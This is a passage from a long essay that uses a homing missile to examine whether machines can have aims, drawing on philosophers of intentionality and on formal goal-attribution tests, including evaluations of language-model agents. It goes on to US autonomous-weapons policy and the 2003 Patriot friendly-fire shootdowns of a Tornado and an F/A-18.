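Dennett accepts this conclusion but says that people's aims are still real. He thinks that a shopping list in someone's head has no more intrinsic intentionality than one on paper. The meaning of the items depends on their role in a larger set of purposes.

This argument gives little reason to think that a homing missile with one steering rule has aims. Even if derived aims can be real, a thing must still have them. The robot seems to have aims because it makes and changes plans, and the missile does neither.

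### Does natural selection intend anything?

In Searle's sense, something has derived intentionality because creatures with minds give it a meaning, as French speakers do with French sentences. Genes have no minds, and Dennett himself says that they "could not be more stupid" and that natural selection has no foresight. A defender of Searle can therefore object that the argument uses "derived" in a different sense for people than for the robot, because the robot got its aims from somebody who already had aims, and natural selection has none.

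Dennett answers that selection can favour a feature for one reason rather than another without anything representing the reason. Selection favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because they make a rhythmic noise. In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, he quotes a critic who in 1868 summed up Darwin's theory as the claim that, to make a perfect machine, "it is not requisite to know how to make it". The critic found this claim absurd, but Dennett thinks it accurately describes Darwin's discovery.

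The heart shows that good design needs no designer, but not that selection had purposes of its own to pass on. Biologists can say that hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood, without adding that anything wanted them to. Dennett agrees that biologists could describe selection this way, but thinks they would lose sight of useful patterns.

A more modest version of the argument doesn't need selection to have intentions. People exist because their ancestors' bodies preserved genes, yet they have aims of their own, and some choose to have no children. So something can have its own aims even if it exists because it served something else. That somebody built the robot to protect her therefore doesn't show that its aims are only hers.

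Shepherds deliberately bred collies to herd, but a collie that slips out at night to round up a neighbour's sheep is doing what it wants, not what any shepherd wants. This comparison helps answer the objection that a robot's aims, unlike ours, could belong to someone who deliberately made it.

Searle could accept this modest conclusion, since he already allows that a man-made machine could think. He would still deny that the robot thinks, on the grounds that it lacks the brain's causal powers. The modest argument rebuts only the claim that a machine can't have its own aims because somebody made it, so it leaves Searle's objection unanswered.

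### Dretske: a signal that learned its job

Fred Dretske wanted to show how the content of a mental state, or what the state is about, could help to explain behaviour, but he worried that it might not. *It Is What You Think* quotes his comparison with a brick that breaks a window. The brick was made in Hoboken, but that is irrelevant to why the window broke. Perhaps a belief moves someone's arm only through its physical properties, and what the belief is about is just as irrelevant.

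The missile's signal seems to be an example of this. The signal moves the fins because of its voltage, and the missile would turn just as before if everybody forgot that the voltage stood for the direction of the ship.

Dretske's solution distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. When a room gets cold, the fall in temperature triggers the thermostat to turn on the heating. The thermostat turns on the heating and not the washing machine because somebody wired it that way, and this wiring is the structuring cause. Dretske thought that content explains behaviour by helping to explain how a creature came to be wired as it is.

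Chandler describes Dretske's example of a hungry rat that learns to press a lever for food when a red light flashes. Some state of the rat's brain indicates the light, but at first this state doesn't make the rat press the lever. Pressing brings food when the light is on, and training connects the state to the pressing. The connection forms because the state indicates the light, so what the state indicates helps to explain why the rat now presses.

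In a hand-designed missile, the signal also moves the fins because it indicates the target's direction, but only by way of the engineers' beliefs. They would have connected it to the fins even if they had been wrong about what it indicated, whereas the rat's training would not have connected a state that had nothing to do with the light. So on Dretske's account, the missile's signal has content only because the engineers gave it that content.

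A guidance system could instead start with random connections, and practice runs could strengthen those that lead to contact with a target. A signal would then come to control the fins because it indicated the target's direction, even if no engineer knew which signal did so. Dretske told Dennett that an artefact could acquire original intentionality in this way, though it could not have it from the start.

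The learning system still differs from the rat because engineers decided that contact would count as success, whereas the rat was hungry before anyone trained it. Learning may therefore give the system a signal with its own content, something like a belief about where the target is, but not a desire to reach it.

Copies are another difficulty for Dretske's account. If a factory copies the finished settings into a thousand new missiles, none of the new missiles has learned anything. The account seems to imply that the original's signal has content of its own and the copies' signals do not, though all the missiles steer identically.

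Fodor objected that nothing marks the end of learning, so it is arbitrary to say when a state's content becomes fixed. Dennett asked why only learning within one lifetime should count. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes other eggs out of the nest without having learned to, and generations of selection shaped its behaviour much as training shaped the rat's. Dretske replied that he did not believe in innate beliefs. That may be right about the cuckoo, but it doesn't explain why a history of selection can't give a state its content.

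### Millikan: functions without intentions

Ruth Millikan's theory relies on this kind of history. Roughly, a thing has a proper function if earlier things of its kind did something that helps to explain why it exists. A heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts kept animals alive by pumping it. Hearts don't need a designer's intentions, or any of their own, to have this function.

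Millikan, in *A Bet With Peacocke* (online 2021), points out that even something entirely new can have a function that comes from evolutionary history. For example, a bee's dance may direct other bees to a place where no flowers have ever grown. The dance still has the function of sending them there, because bees evolved to dance in ways that lead others to food.

A similar history can give a missile a function. If a navy keeps ordering one model because earlier missiles of that model reached ships, the function of its steering is to reach ships. A first prototype has no such history, so its function has to come from what its engineers wanted. The learning system kept the settings that led to contact in practice runs, and the factory copied those settings because they worked. The copies therefore have the same function as the original, though they never learned anything.

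Millikan also offers a way to decide what a signal is about. According to a passage that Chandler quotes, it is about whatever feature of the world must be present, and correctly mapped, for the signal's user to succeed. For example, a frog will snap at a lead pellet as readily as at a fly. Snapping helped earlier frogs survive only when it got them food, so the signal from the frog's eye is about food, and the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet. If the signal were about any small dark moving thing, the frog would have made no mistake.

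By the same rule, what counts as an error for a missile depends on why people kept making that model. A missile that follows a decoy has made an error because its model stayed in production by reaching ships. We could not identify the error from the missile's behaviour alone. If the navy had instead chosen the model purely on the results of trials with noisy floats, finding a float would have been a success, and following a similar decoy would not be an error.

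A missile can therefore have a function, and a signal about a ship, without having any intention. Like the heart, it can perform its function without being committed to doing so.

### Where a purpose came from and whose it is

Jonas said that a torpedo serves a purpose but does not have one. People who defend this view often fail to distinguish the claim that the purpose came from outside the torpedo from the claim that it is not now the torpedo's own.

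Suppose an admiral orders a captain to find a missing ship. The aim came from the admiral, but the captain soon has it too. He plans the search, turns down easier work and may carry on after the admiral has lost interest. A postman who delivers the admiral's sealed orders also serves this aim, but he doesn't have it, because he doesn't know what the orders are. The aim came from the admiral in both cases, so its origin can't explain why only the captain has it.

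The ability to keep working without its maker is also not enough to make a machine's purpose its own. A torpedo may keep following a ship after the crew that fired it has changed its mind, but a clock keeps time after the clockmaker has died.

If a freak accident in a scrapyard assembled an exact copy of a homing missile, the copy would have no borrowed purpose, because nobody designed it. It would turn towards ships for the same mechanical reasons as the original, but having no makers would not give it a desire to reach them. So if an ordinary missile has no aims of its own, the reason is not that engineers built it. A better reason is that, unlike the captain, it makes no plans, has no other aim to weigh against reaching the ship, and cannot decide to give up.

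An accidental copy of Dennett's robot would make plans and abandon them just as the original does. Dretske and Millikan would object that neither copy has the history that gives its states their content, so at first the robot's "plans" would not be about anything. But that history can include training or selection that people carried out on purpose, so their objection does not rule out a machine with makers having aims of its own.

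## 2018 to 2026: formal tests for attributing a goal

An observer has to decide when to treat a missile as having a goal, whoever the missile's purpose belongs to. Dennett called this decision pragmatic and gave no way to calculate it. Since 2018 several research groups, most of them in artificial intelligence, have tried to provide one.

### Agents against devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system. A device description states directly which output follows each input, such as "when there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent description gives the system a goal, and the observer works out which outputs would achieve it. The scheme leaves out the design stance, so a missile's steering rule counts as a device description.

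The observer watches the system and asks how probable each description made what it did. This probability is the description's likelihood. Bayes' rule then gives

odds after watching = odds before watching × (likelihood for the agent ÷ likelihood for the device).

Suppose a missile can turn only left or right, and it makes ten turns, all towards the ship. An agent model, in which the missile has the goal of reaching the ship but sometimes errs, gives each turn a probability of 0.9. A device model, in which the missile turns at random, gives each turn 0.5. Each turn favours the agent model by a factor of 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, and all ten favour it by 1.8¹⁰, or about 357 to 1. An observer who began with odds of 100 to 1 against the agent model ends with odds of about 3.6 to 1 in its favour. If one of the ten turns had gone the wrong way, the evidence for the agent model would have been only 1.8⁹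 × (0.1 ÷ 0.5), or about 40 to 1, and this observer would still have favoured the device model.

But a device that turns at random is a weak alternative to the goal model. A stronger one is a device model that contains the steering rule and, like the goal model, gives each turn towards the ship a probability of 0.9. The two likelihoods are then equal, so watching more turns doesn't change the odds between the models. The observer can favour one over the other only through the prior odds, which are set before watching.

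Orseau and colleagues give agents and devices equal priors overall, but suggest favouring short descriptions within each group. A description that takes ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ). If one used these weights to compare a 20-bit steering rule with a 23-bit goal, the rule would start with 2³ = 8 times the goal's weight. Orseau and colleagues think a thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. A missile with one steering rule seems borderline too. By contrast, the part of the Go-playing program AlphaGo that proposes moves has a simple goal, to win at Go, but a device description of it is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

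Even for AlphaGo, the advantage of the agent description is limited. If the possible devices include every computer program, one of them computes the best action for any given goal. Describing an agent as a device then never requires a description longer than its goal plus that program.

### A triangle among balloons

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the balloons. The possible devices could react only to the square in front of them and to their own last move.

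| What the triangle did | Which description won |
|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device, overwhelmingly |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent, by about 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough | Agent, by nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device, overwhelmingly |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device, with a probability of 0.92 |

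The inefficient route to the blue balloon still counted as strong evidence of a goal, because the balloon was so hard to reach that random errors or simple reactions would rarely have led there.

In another run, the triangle headed towards one balloon and then switched to another. An agent model with a single fixed goal predicted this worse than the device models did, but an agent model that allowed the goal to change did much better than either. By this method, a missile that switches from one ship to a louder one can still count as an agent, even if neither ship is its fixed goal.

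The results also depend on which devices the observer considers. None of the devices in the experiment could detect the direction of a balloon, which is the information a homing missile uses. On an open grid, assuming a device that always moved towards the magenta balloon would have predicted a straight run to it as well as assuming a goal did. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence and describe the final probability as subjective.

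### Could its internal states be beliefs?

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume that the observer already knows how the machine works internally and wants to know whether its internal states could stand for beliefs. A POMDP is a mathematical problem in which someone must act well without seeing the whole situation.

Their observer assigns a belief to each internal state. A belief here is a set of probabilities, such as a 70 per cent chance that the ship is on the left. The assignment is consistent if it meets two conditions:

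- Whenever a signal moves the machine into a new state, the belief assigned to that state is the one that Bayes' rule gives.
- In every state, the machine does whatever is best for some fixed goal, given the belief assigned to that state.

Suppose a missile's present state stands for a 70 per cent chance that the ship is on the left. Its sensor is right 80 per cent of the time, the ship has not moved, and the sensor now signals "left". Bayes' rule gives

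(0.7 × 0.8) ÷ (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.56 ÷ 0.62, or about 0.90.

The signal therefore has to move the missile into a state that stands for 90 per cent. If the observer has taken that state to stand for 75 per cent, the interpretation fails.

Biehl and Virgo prove that some machines meet both conditions. Their example comes from a control problem that E. J. Sondik solved in 1978. The machine stores one number between 0 and 1, interpreted as a probability, and gives one output when the number is below 0.1188 and another otherwise. For them, an agent is a machine together with such an interpretation.

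The beliefs must be consistent but need not be correct, so a missile can "believe" in a ship that isn't there. However, updating must follow Bayes' rule exactly, which probably excludes people, who follow it only roughly.

The conditions do not seem to exclude a missile with one steering rule. Suppose its only internal state is the latest signal. An observer can say that the missile is always certain the ship is where the signal indicates, and that its goal is to turn by half the error, though this goal just restates the steering rule. The missile's "beliefs" then change as Bayes' rule requires, and each turn is the best one for this goal.

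### A goal for every stone

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that interpretations of this empty kind are always available. They ignore what is inside a system and consider what it would do after every possible series of inputs. They then attribute a belief and a goal together, as an imagined environment and an event in it that counts as success. The attribution is permissible if no other behaviour would make success more likely to happen at least once in that environment.

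Every system has at least one permissible goal attribution. A missile that steers at random, for example, has one in which it is certain to succeed whatever it does. This attribution is trivial because any other behaviour would fit it too.

An attribution is more informative if it makes the system's actual behaviour the *only* best behaviour. McGregor and colleagues prove that such an attribution exists exactly when the behaviour is deterministic, meaning it involves no chance. For any deterministic system, one can imagine an environment where even one departure from its actual behaviour would make success impossible. On this account, a stone lies still because it believes that moving would make success impossible, much like Dennett's lectern. Random behaviour is a mixture of deterministic behaviours, so if the mixture is best, the behaviours in it must be equally good, and the mixture can't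 be the only best behaviour.

Limits on memory can change this result. In a classic problem, an absent-minded driver must pass one motorway exit and take the next to get home. The exits look the same, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always exits or never exits, he never gets home. If he tosses a coin at each exit, he gets home a quarter of the time, which is the best a driver with no memory can do.

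Their framework also shows that beliefs inferred from behaviour can be misleading. Suppose a searcher needs to succeed only once and cannot tell which of two situations it is in. There is a 90 per cent chance that it has already succeeded and is in situation X, where doing A would bring another success. Otherwise it has not yet succeeded and is in situation Y, where only B would succeed. The best action is B. An observer might conclude that the searcher was confident of being in Y, when it chose B only because its choice makes no difference in X.

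McGregor and colleagues call their result on deterministic behaviour "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", and a challenge for anyone who hopes to pick out agents by their behaviour, as Orseau and colleagues do. An observer can meet the challenge by listing only a few plausible goals, or by giving less weight to long descriptions, since the stone's peculiar belief would take at least as long to describe as its behaviour. But the stone is then ruled out by the observer's list or weighting, not by its behaviour. McGregor and colleagues admit that their own framework can't rank one attribution above another. They suspect that a ranking will have to account for limits on what a system can compute or remember.

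### Would it steer differently if its fins worked backwards?

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues make two objections to the method of Orseau and colleagues. The first uses the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Someone who looks only at the rock's behaviour could say that it is doing the best thing possible to stop the water. The second is that the method has little to work with when a system makes only one simple choice, because a description of the choice is about as short as a description of any goal.

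Kenton and colleagues propose that a system is an agent if it would adapt its policy to a change in how its actions affect the world. A policy is the whole rule that links what a system detects to what it does. The rock fails this test because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse on icy ground, with one square to its left and one to its right. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it goes left, its chance is 0.30. If an experimenter then puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, a mouse that wants cheese will start going left. Kenton and colleagues give procedures that use such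 experiments to identify which parts of a system make decisions and what those decisions are for, and they prove that the procedures work under certain assumptions.

A missile that turns left because its target ship has turned left has not adapted its policy in this sense, because it is still following the same rule. Someone could test the missile by reversing the connections to its fins, so that every command to turn left turns it right. It would go on issuing the same commands and fly away from the ship, so it would fail the test.

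If the engineers had known that the fins worked backwards, they would have reversed the steering rule too, so the missile and its design process together pass the test. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a thermostat connected to a heater that cools the room. They also apply this reasoning to programs that learn by trial and error. The training process would produce a different policy if actions had different effects, but the finished program usually would not change. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them.

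This partly agrees with Jonas, who said the torpedo's purpose belonged to people. But his reason was that only living things have purposes, and a training process can pass the adaptation test without being alive. A missile could also pass part of the test if it tried out its fins after launch and corrected its own steering rule when they worked backwards. The result also depends on how much time the system gets, because the mouse learns over many trials and a missile has only one flight.

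*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) uses this definition for what it calls "functional agency", which concerns how a system works, not whether it has experiences.

### How goal-directed is it?

The adaptation test gives only a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure goal-directedness by degree. Starting from Dennett's idea that a goal is worth ascribing when it helps prediction, they calculate how much it helps:

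1. Choose a candidate goal and express it as a score, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For each average score that a system could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. This covers good and bad pursuers of the goal while assuming nothing else about them.
3. Take whichever of these policies best predicts what the system actually does, and subtract the result for pure guessing.

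Step 2 applies the principle of maximum entropy, so they call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a choice between two options, where the system takes the better one with probability p, it comes to

MEG = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + ln 2.

A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19. One that chooses at random scores 0, and one that always goes towards the cheese scores the maximum of 0.69. A missile that turns towards its ship nine times out of ten scores 0.37 per turn, or about 3.7 over ten turns. This is the natural logarithm of 40, and nine turns out of ten towards the ship gave evidence of 40 to 1. So MEG measures how strongly a system's behaviour can be expected to favour the goal over chance.

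MacDermott and colleagues prove that doubling all the scores makes no difference, and that a system gets zero for any goal it cannot affect. They also point out that a system that always does the worst thing for a goal gets as high a value as one that always does the best. A missile that always turned away from the ship would get 0.69, like one that always turned towards it. They mention that one could add a minus sign for systems that do worse than chance.

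The test compares goal-based predictions only with pure chance, not with a steering rule. A missile that always turns towards its target ship therefore gets the maximum score, although a one-line rule predicts its turns just as well. A marble rolling in a bowl would also get the maximum score if someone treated "left or right" as its choice and the bottom of the bowl as its goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. They ask whether a mouse that runs to cheese wants that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. All three goals often fit the same behavior, just as "hit the hull" and "make the hull ring" fit the same torpedo. In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows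 the mouse whichever way it goes, so heading for the black hole looks the same as wandering at random.

The score depends on the goal and the options that someone put into the model. But two people who use the same model, the same scoring method and the same record of the mouse's movements will get the same number.

### Language models in a maze

A system may have a goal but miss it because it lacks ability. A missile that turns too slowly to catch a fast boat may still be following the boat as closely as it can. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) try to separate lack of ability from lack of goal-directedness. They estimate a language model's abilities, work out how well it would perform if it used them fully, and compare this with its actual performance. They tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four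 tasks that required several abilities at once, and found that most were not fully goal-directed. They interpret the shortfall as unwillingness to use an ability, but a model may lack the ability to combine its other abilities.

Another approach is to look for the goal inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's internal settings which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They infer that networks do not store goals directly, since many different settings can serve the same goal. This is a reason to doubt that a network has a single "goal" setting, but the experiment covered only very simple networks and examined only their settings, not their activity while running.

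Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI. They gave it a written map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time, with ten runs on each of 300 grids. The model chose the best available move 97.3 per cent of the time on 7 by 7 grids, but 78.7 per cent of the time on 15 by 15 grids. It did so 100 per cent of the time when there were no walls and 66.6 per cent of the time in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

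In one variant, the grid contained a key that opened nothing. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in games, and that this association sometimes overrode its instructions.

A model can make a wrong move because its map of the grid is mistaken or because its goal is weak. To distinguish the two, Arghal and colleagues trained a small separate network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. It identified around 70 per cent of the squares correctly, and on average placed the model and its goal less than two squares from their true positions. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many of the model's errors came from a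 mistaken map, as when a torpedo pursues a stray echo.

The model's internal activity contains information about where the goal is, but nobody has yet shown that the model uses the reconstructed map to choose its moves. With only four possible moves, some wrong moves would be right on an inaccurate map by chance. The reconstructed maps also matched the model's moves slightly less well overall than the real grids did, at 82.5 per cent against about 87. When Arghal and colleagues altered the activity at a single layer of the network, the moves did not change. They changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, and then only at certain points in the text.

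### Fit and literal truth

The tests give different results for the same homing missile. The results in the table are for a missile that has one fixed steering rule and always turns towards its target ship.

| Test | Result for the missile |
|---|---|
| Agent-and-device comparison | Agent if every rival device predicts badly; if one has the steering rule, the priors decide |
| Consistency of internal states | Passes, at least with the steering rule restated as a goal |
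| Permissible belief-and-goal attribution | Passes, like every other system |
| Adaptation to changed effects | Fails alone; passes together with its design process |
| MEG | Maximum score |

These results are compatible because each test defines "agent" or "goal-directed" in its own way. A test can therefore settle whether the missile has a goal only after someone has decided what having a goal involves.

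More data would not help with that decision. Suppose one observer thinks the missile really wants the ship, and another thinks it only behaves as if it did. Both give each turn towards the ship a probability of 0.9, so observing the turns favours neither view. Looking inside the missile won't settle the disagreement if they agree about the mechanism, and neither will reversing the fins if both expect the missile to fly away. McGregor and colleagues study what it means to treat a system *as if* it were an agent, and deliberately take no position on whether a true agent needs something more.

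Dennett would deny that the two observers disagree, provided their predictions are the same in every case. Searle and Jonas would say that they do disagree, and that which observer is right depends on the causal powers of brains or on the needs of living things, neither of which these tests measure.

The tests can still count against a particular claim, such as the claim that the missile will steer round a rock because it wants to hit the ship. But steering round the rock would not by itself show that the missile had an intention. In these tests, a goal is an event that the system's behaviour makes more likely or a score that the behaviour tends to raise, and a system can do either without being committed to anything.

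## 2003 to 2026: operators, self-guiding weapons and AI agents

The people who launch a missile are usually committed to a goal, whether or not the missile itself can be. An officer who fires at a ship intends to sink it, and we can know this without a formal test. How much of the missile's behaviour this intention explains depends on the kind of weapon and on the question being asked.

| System | Why did someone launch it? | Why did it turn just then? | Why did it strike this object? | Why did it strike the wrong one? |
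|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided shell | The crew's purpose | Mechanism: gravity and the air bent its path | The crew's aim, and the mechanism of its flight | The crew's mistake, or a gust of wind |
| Steered missile | The crew's purpose | The operator's present intention | The operator's choice of target, and each correction | The operator's mistake, or a fault in the controls |
| Homing missile | The crew's purpose | Mechanism: the target moved and the signal changed | The operator's earlier choice, and the mechanism that kept following it | Mechanism, if it switched to another signal; the operator's mistake, if he chose the wrong ship |
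| Target-selecting system | The purpose of whoever activated it | Mechanism: the target moved and the signal changed | Design: the object fitted the selection rule, within limits that people set | Design, if the rule was too broad; the operator's mistake, if he set the wrong limits |

People's purposes explain every missile launch, but they explain a particular turn in flight only when a person is steering. The question of why a missile hit a particular object often needs two answers. For example, a homing missile might hit one ship rather than the ship behind it because an officer chose that target, and hit the ship rather than empty water because the missile's steering worked.

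A missile's mechanism can explain why it hit a barge, but the barge was the wrong target only because somebody wanted to hit something else.

The table is for a missile with one steering rule, so it does not include the missile's own goal. If a weapon can search again after losing contact and steer around obstacles, then by Bennett's unity condition, "it was trying to reach the ship" might be a better answer to the question about the turn. That answer would still not explain why anyone launched the weapon.

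### Changing the officer's mind

We can test whether an operator's present intention explains a missile's course by imagining that only the intention changes. Suppose an officer launches a missile at a ship and decides ten seconds later to spare the ship.

Suppose an operator launches a missile at a ship and then changes his mind. If he is steering the missile, he turns it away, so his present intention explains its course. A homing missile keeps turning toward the ship because its steering rule, turn = k × error, does not include what he wants. If the ship is 20 degrees to the left and k = 0.5, the missile turns 10 degrees left whether or not he still wants the ship sunk.

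The homing missile is following this ship because of what the operator decided before the launch, not because of what he intends now. If he had changed his mind before launching it, the missile would have followed another ship or stayed where it was.

The test has to change what the officer intends, not just what he wants. If he is steering under orders, he might begin to hope that the missile will miss but still steer it accurately. That hope wouldn't change the missile's course unless he decided to miss.

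Some weapons fall between the two cases. For example, a homing missile may have a link that lets the officer call it off. If he could call it off but doesn't, his continuing intention helps to explain why the missile is still flying, but not why it has just turned left rather than right.

With a target-selecting system, the human decision may come much earlier. Someone might activate the system on Monday and go off duty, and on Wednesday it might select a ship that nobody knew about on Monday. Changing that person's mind on Tuesday would make no difference unless somebody could switch the system off. The person's purpose explains why the system was active, but the person couldn't have intended to hit that particular ship.

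The test is about what affects the weapon's course. Jonas's commander might answer that the weapon still serves the purpose he had when he gave the order, and that may be so, but the test doesn't depend on whose purpose the weapon serves.

### Where the operator lets go

US policy classifies weapons by what the operator still has to do. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. Under the 2023 version, as quoted by DefenseScoop, a weapon system is autonomous if, after somebody switches it on, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from "an operator". The wording in the 2012 version was "a human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the word "human" was removed but treats the definition as otherwise unchanged.

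This was still the latest public version in late September 2026. *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*, an article in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, reports that President Trump issued a memorandum that June ordering an update within 90 days, but that the Pentagon had not yet published one.

As Just Security explains the definition, the operator gives up control when the weapon is deployed, before it selects a target. After that, changing the operator's mind doesn't affect which target the weapon selects or what course it takes. If a supervisor can override the system, changing the supervisor's mind can still affect the outcome if the supervisor notices in time what the system is about to do.

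The operator still decides whether to activate the weapon. The Department of Defense requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must also follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement, which state when a force may fire.

The phrase "appropriate levels" doesn't specify which steps of an attack a person has to judge. CNAS, a think tank in Washington, describes an attack as a sequence that can include finding a possible target, tracking it, identifying it, ranking it against others, timing the shot and guiding the weapon in (CNAS, 2021). A machine can do some of these steps and a person the rest. A person who only times the shot has exercised judgement, but that judgement doesn't explain how the object got on the list of targets.

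Segye Ilbo, citing the Washington Post, reports that negotiators in Geneva in September 2026 removed a provision from a draft UN text on such weapons. The provision would have required a person to review, before an attack, any military target that an AI system had picked. Such a review would put a human decision behind every strike, but two accidents in 2003 raise doubts about how much of a strike that decision would explain.

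### The Tornado

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system. During the invasion of Iraq, its job was to stop ballistic missiles, and its crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar.

Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait, the second of a pair. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their system tracked the aircraft and displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. Their equipment sent a signal asking the aircraft to identify itself as a friend, but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and their missile hit the Tornado just after the pilot had begun his descent, killing both men aboard.

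*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports US Central Command's conclusion that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense". This is an ordinary intentional explanation. The crew fired because they wanted to protect themselves and believed that a missile was coming. They hit the object on their screen, as they intended, but they did not intend to hit a Tornado. Anscombe's work made familiar this sort of case, where an act is intentional under one description but not under another.

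The crew's false belief also fits Dennett's account, in which false beliefs rest on true ones. The crew correctly believed that the symbol was on the screen and that nothing had answered.

But the crew's aims and beliefs don't explain why the screen showed a missile. The Patriot's computer classified objects by their flight path and other characteristics, including whether they answered the identification signal. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on the many types in existence worldwide. The RAF board of inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met the computer's criteria as it started to descend.

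The aircraft's descent fitted the criteria for a missile. Saying that the computer "believed" the aircraft was a missile adds little to this, and it might suggest that the computer had considered the alternatives.

The criteria also don't explain why the aircraft failed to reply. The board concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that the crew didn't know about, most likely a failed power supply. A reply in the encrypted mode would have prevented the classification. The battery was also missing the codes for a second, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, and the board thought this had made the accident more likely. But if a power failure had disabled both modes, the missing codes would have made no difference.

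The board listed eight contributory factors, and Caplin (2004), the British defence minister who announced its findings, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. Central Command officials attributed the misidentification to the failed equipment on the aircraft. These accounts are compatible, like the physician's and the carriage-builder's accounts of a fatal crash in van Fraassen's example. The fault explains why the computer misclassified this Tornado rather than classifying it correctly, but the classification criteria are needed to explain why an aircraft with a faulty reply was classified as a missile rather than as an unidentified aircraft.

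One of the eight factors was "autonomous Patriot battery operation". "Autonomous" here means that the crew were working apart from their headquarters, which is unrelated to the Pentagon's definition. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poorer picture of the airspace.

### Two purposes, one flight path

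The Tornado's path also had a real purpose, since the pilot was coming down to land, but to the crew on the ground it looked like an attack on them. Scheffler pointed out that one piece of behaviour can fit several goals. That usually seems harmless, because it makes little difference whether a torpedo is trying to hit a hull or make it ring, but here one possible goal was to land and the other was to kill the crew on the ground.

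The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But waiting is a poor strategy against a real missile, and the crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

Something similar happened on 2 April, when two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq. *The Washington Post* summarised Central Command's findings in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One Patriot battery mistook a jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which recorded the jet's path as a missile's. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake and decided that the missile was aimed at it and the unit it was defending. Each report made everyone more confident that the jet was a missile. Two Patriot missiles brought it down and killed its pilot, Lieutenant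 Nathan White.

The crews had attributed a target to a missile that did not exist. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed if they shared a source of error. Suppose each battery mistakes one aircraft in 1,000 for a missile. If their errors are independent, both will misidentify one aircraft in a million. If their errors have the same cause, such as software that misreads a certain kind of flight path, both will misidentify nearly one in 1,000, and the second report adds almost no evidence.

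Central Command's summary did not explain why the operators mistook a plane for a faster missile, so it is unclear which case this was. Accounts of the final order also differ. The Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch, whereas NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* describes an order to make the battery ready to launch. If NBC's version is right, we cannot tell from the order alone who or what released the missiles.

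### Would another crew have fired?

Both inquiries found human decisions behind the launches. The changed-wishes test gives a clear result in the Tornado case, because the crew had a minute to decide, and if they had chosen to hold fire, there would have been no launch.

But if another crew with the same training, screen and rules would also have fired, then whatever was special about the first crew explains very little. Major General Michael Vane, the commander who asked for a study of the accidents, seems to have had this in mind. According to Hawley (2007), in the Army Research Laboratory report *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Vane wanted to know how the air-defence branch had got into a situation where the two accidents were almost inevitable, and did not want another dissection of the accidents themselves.

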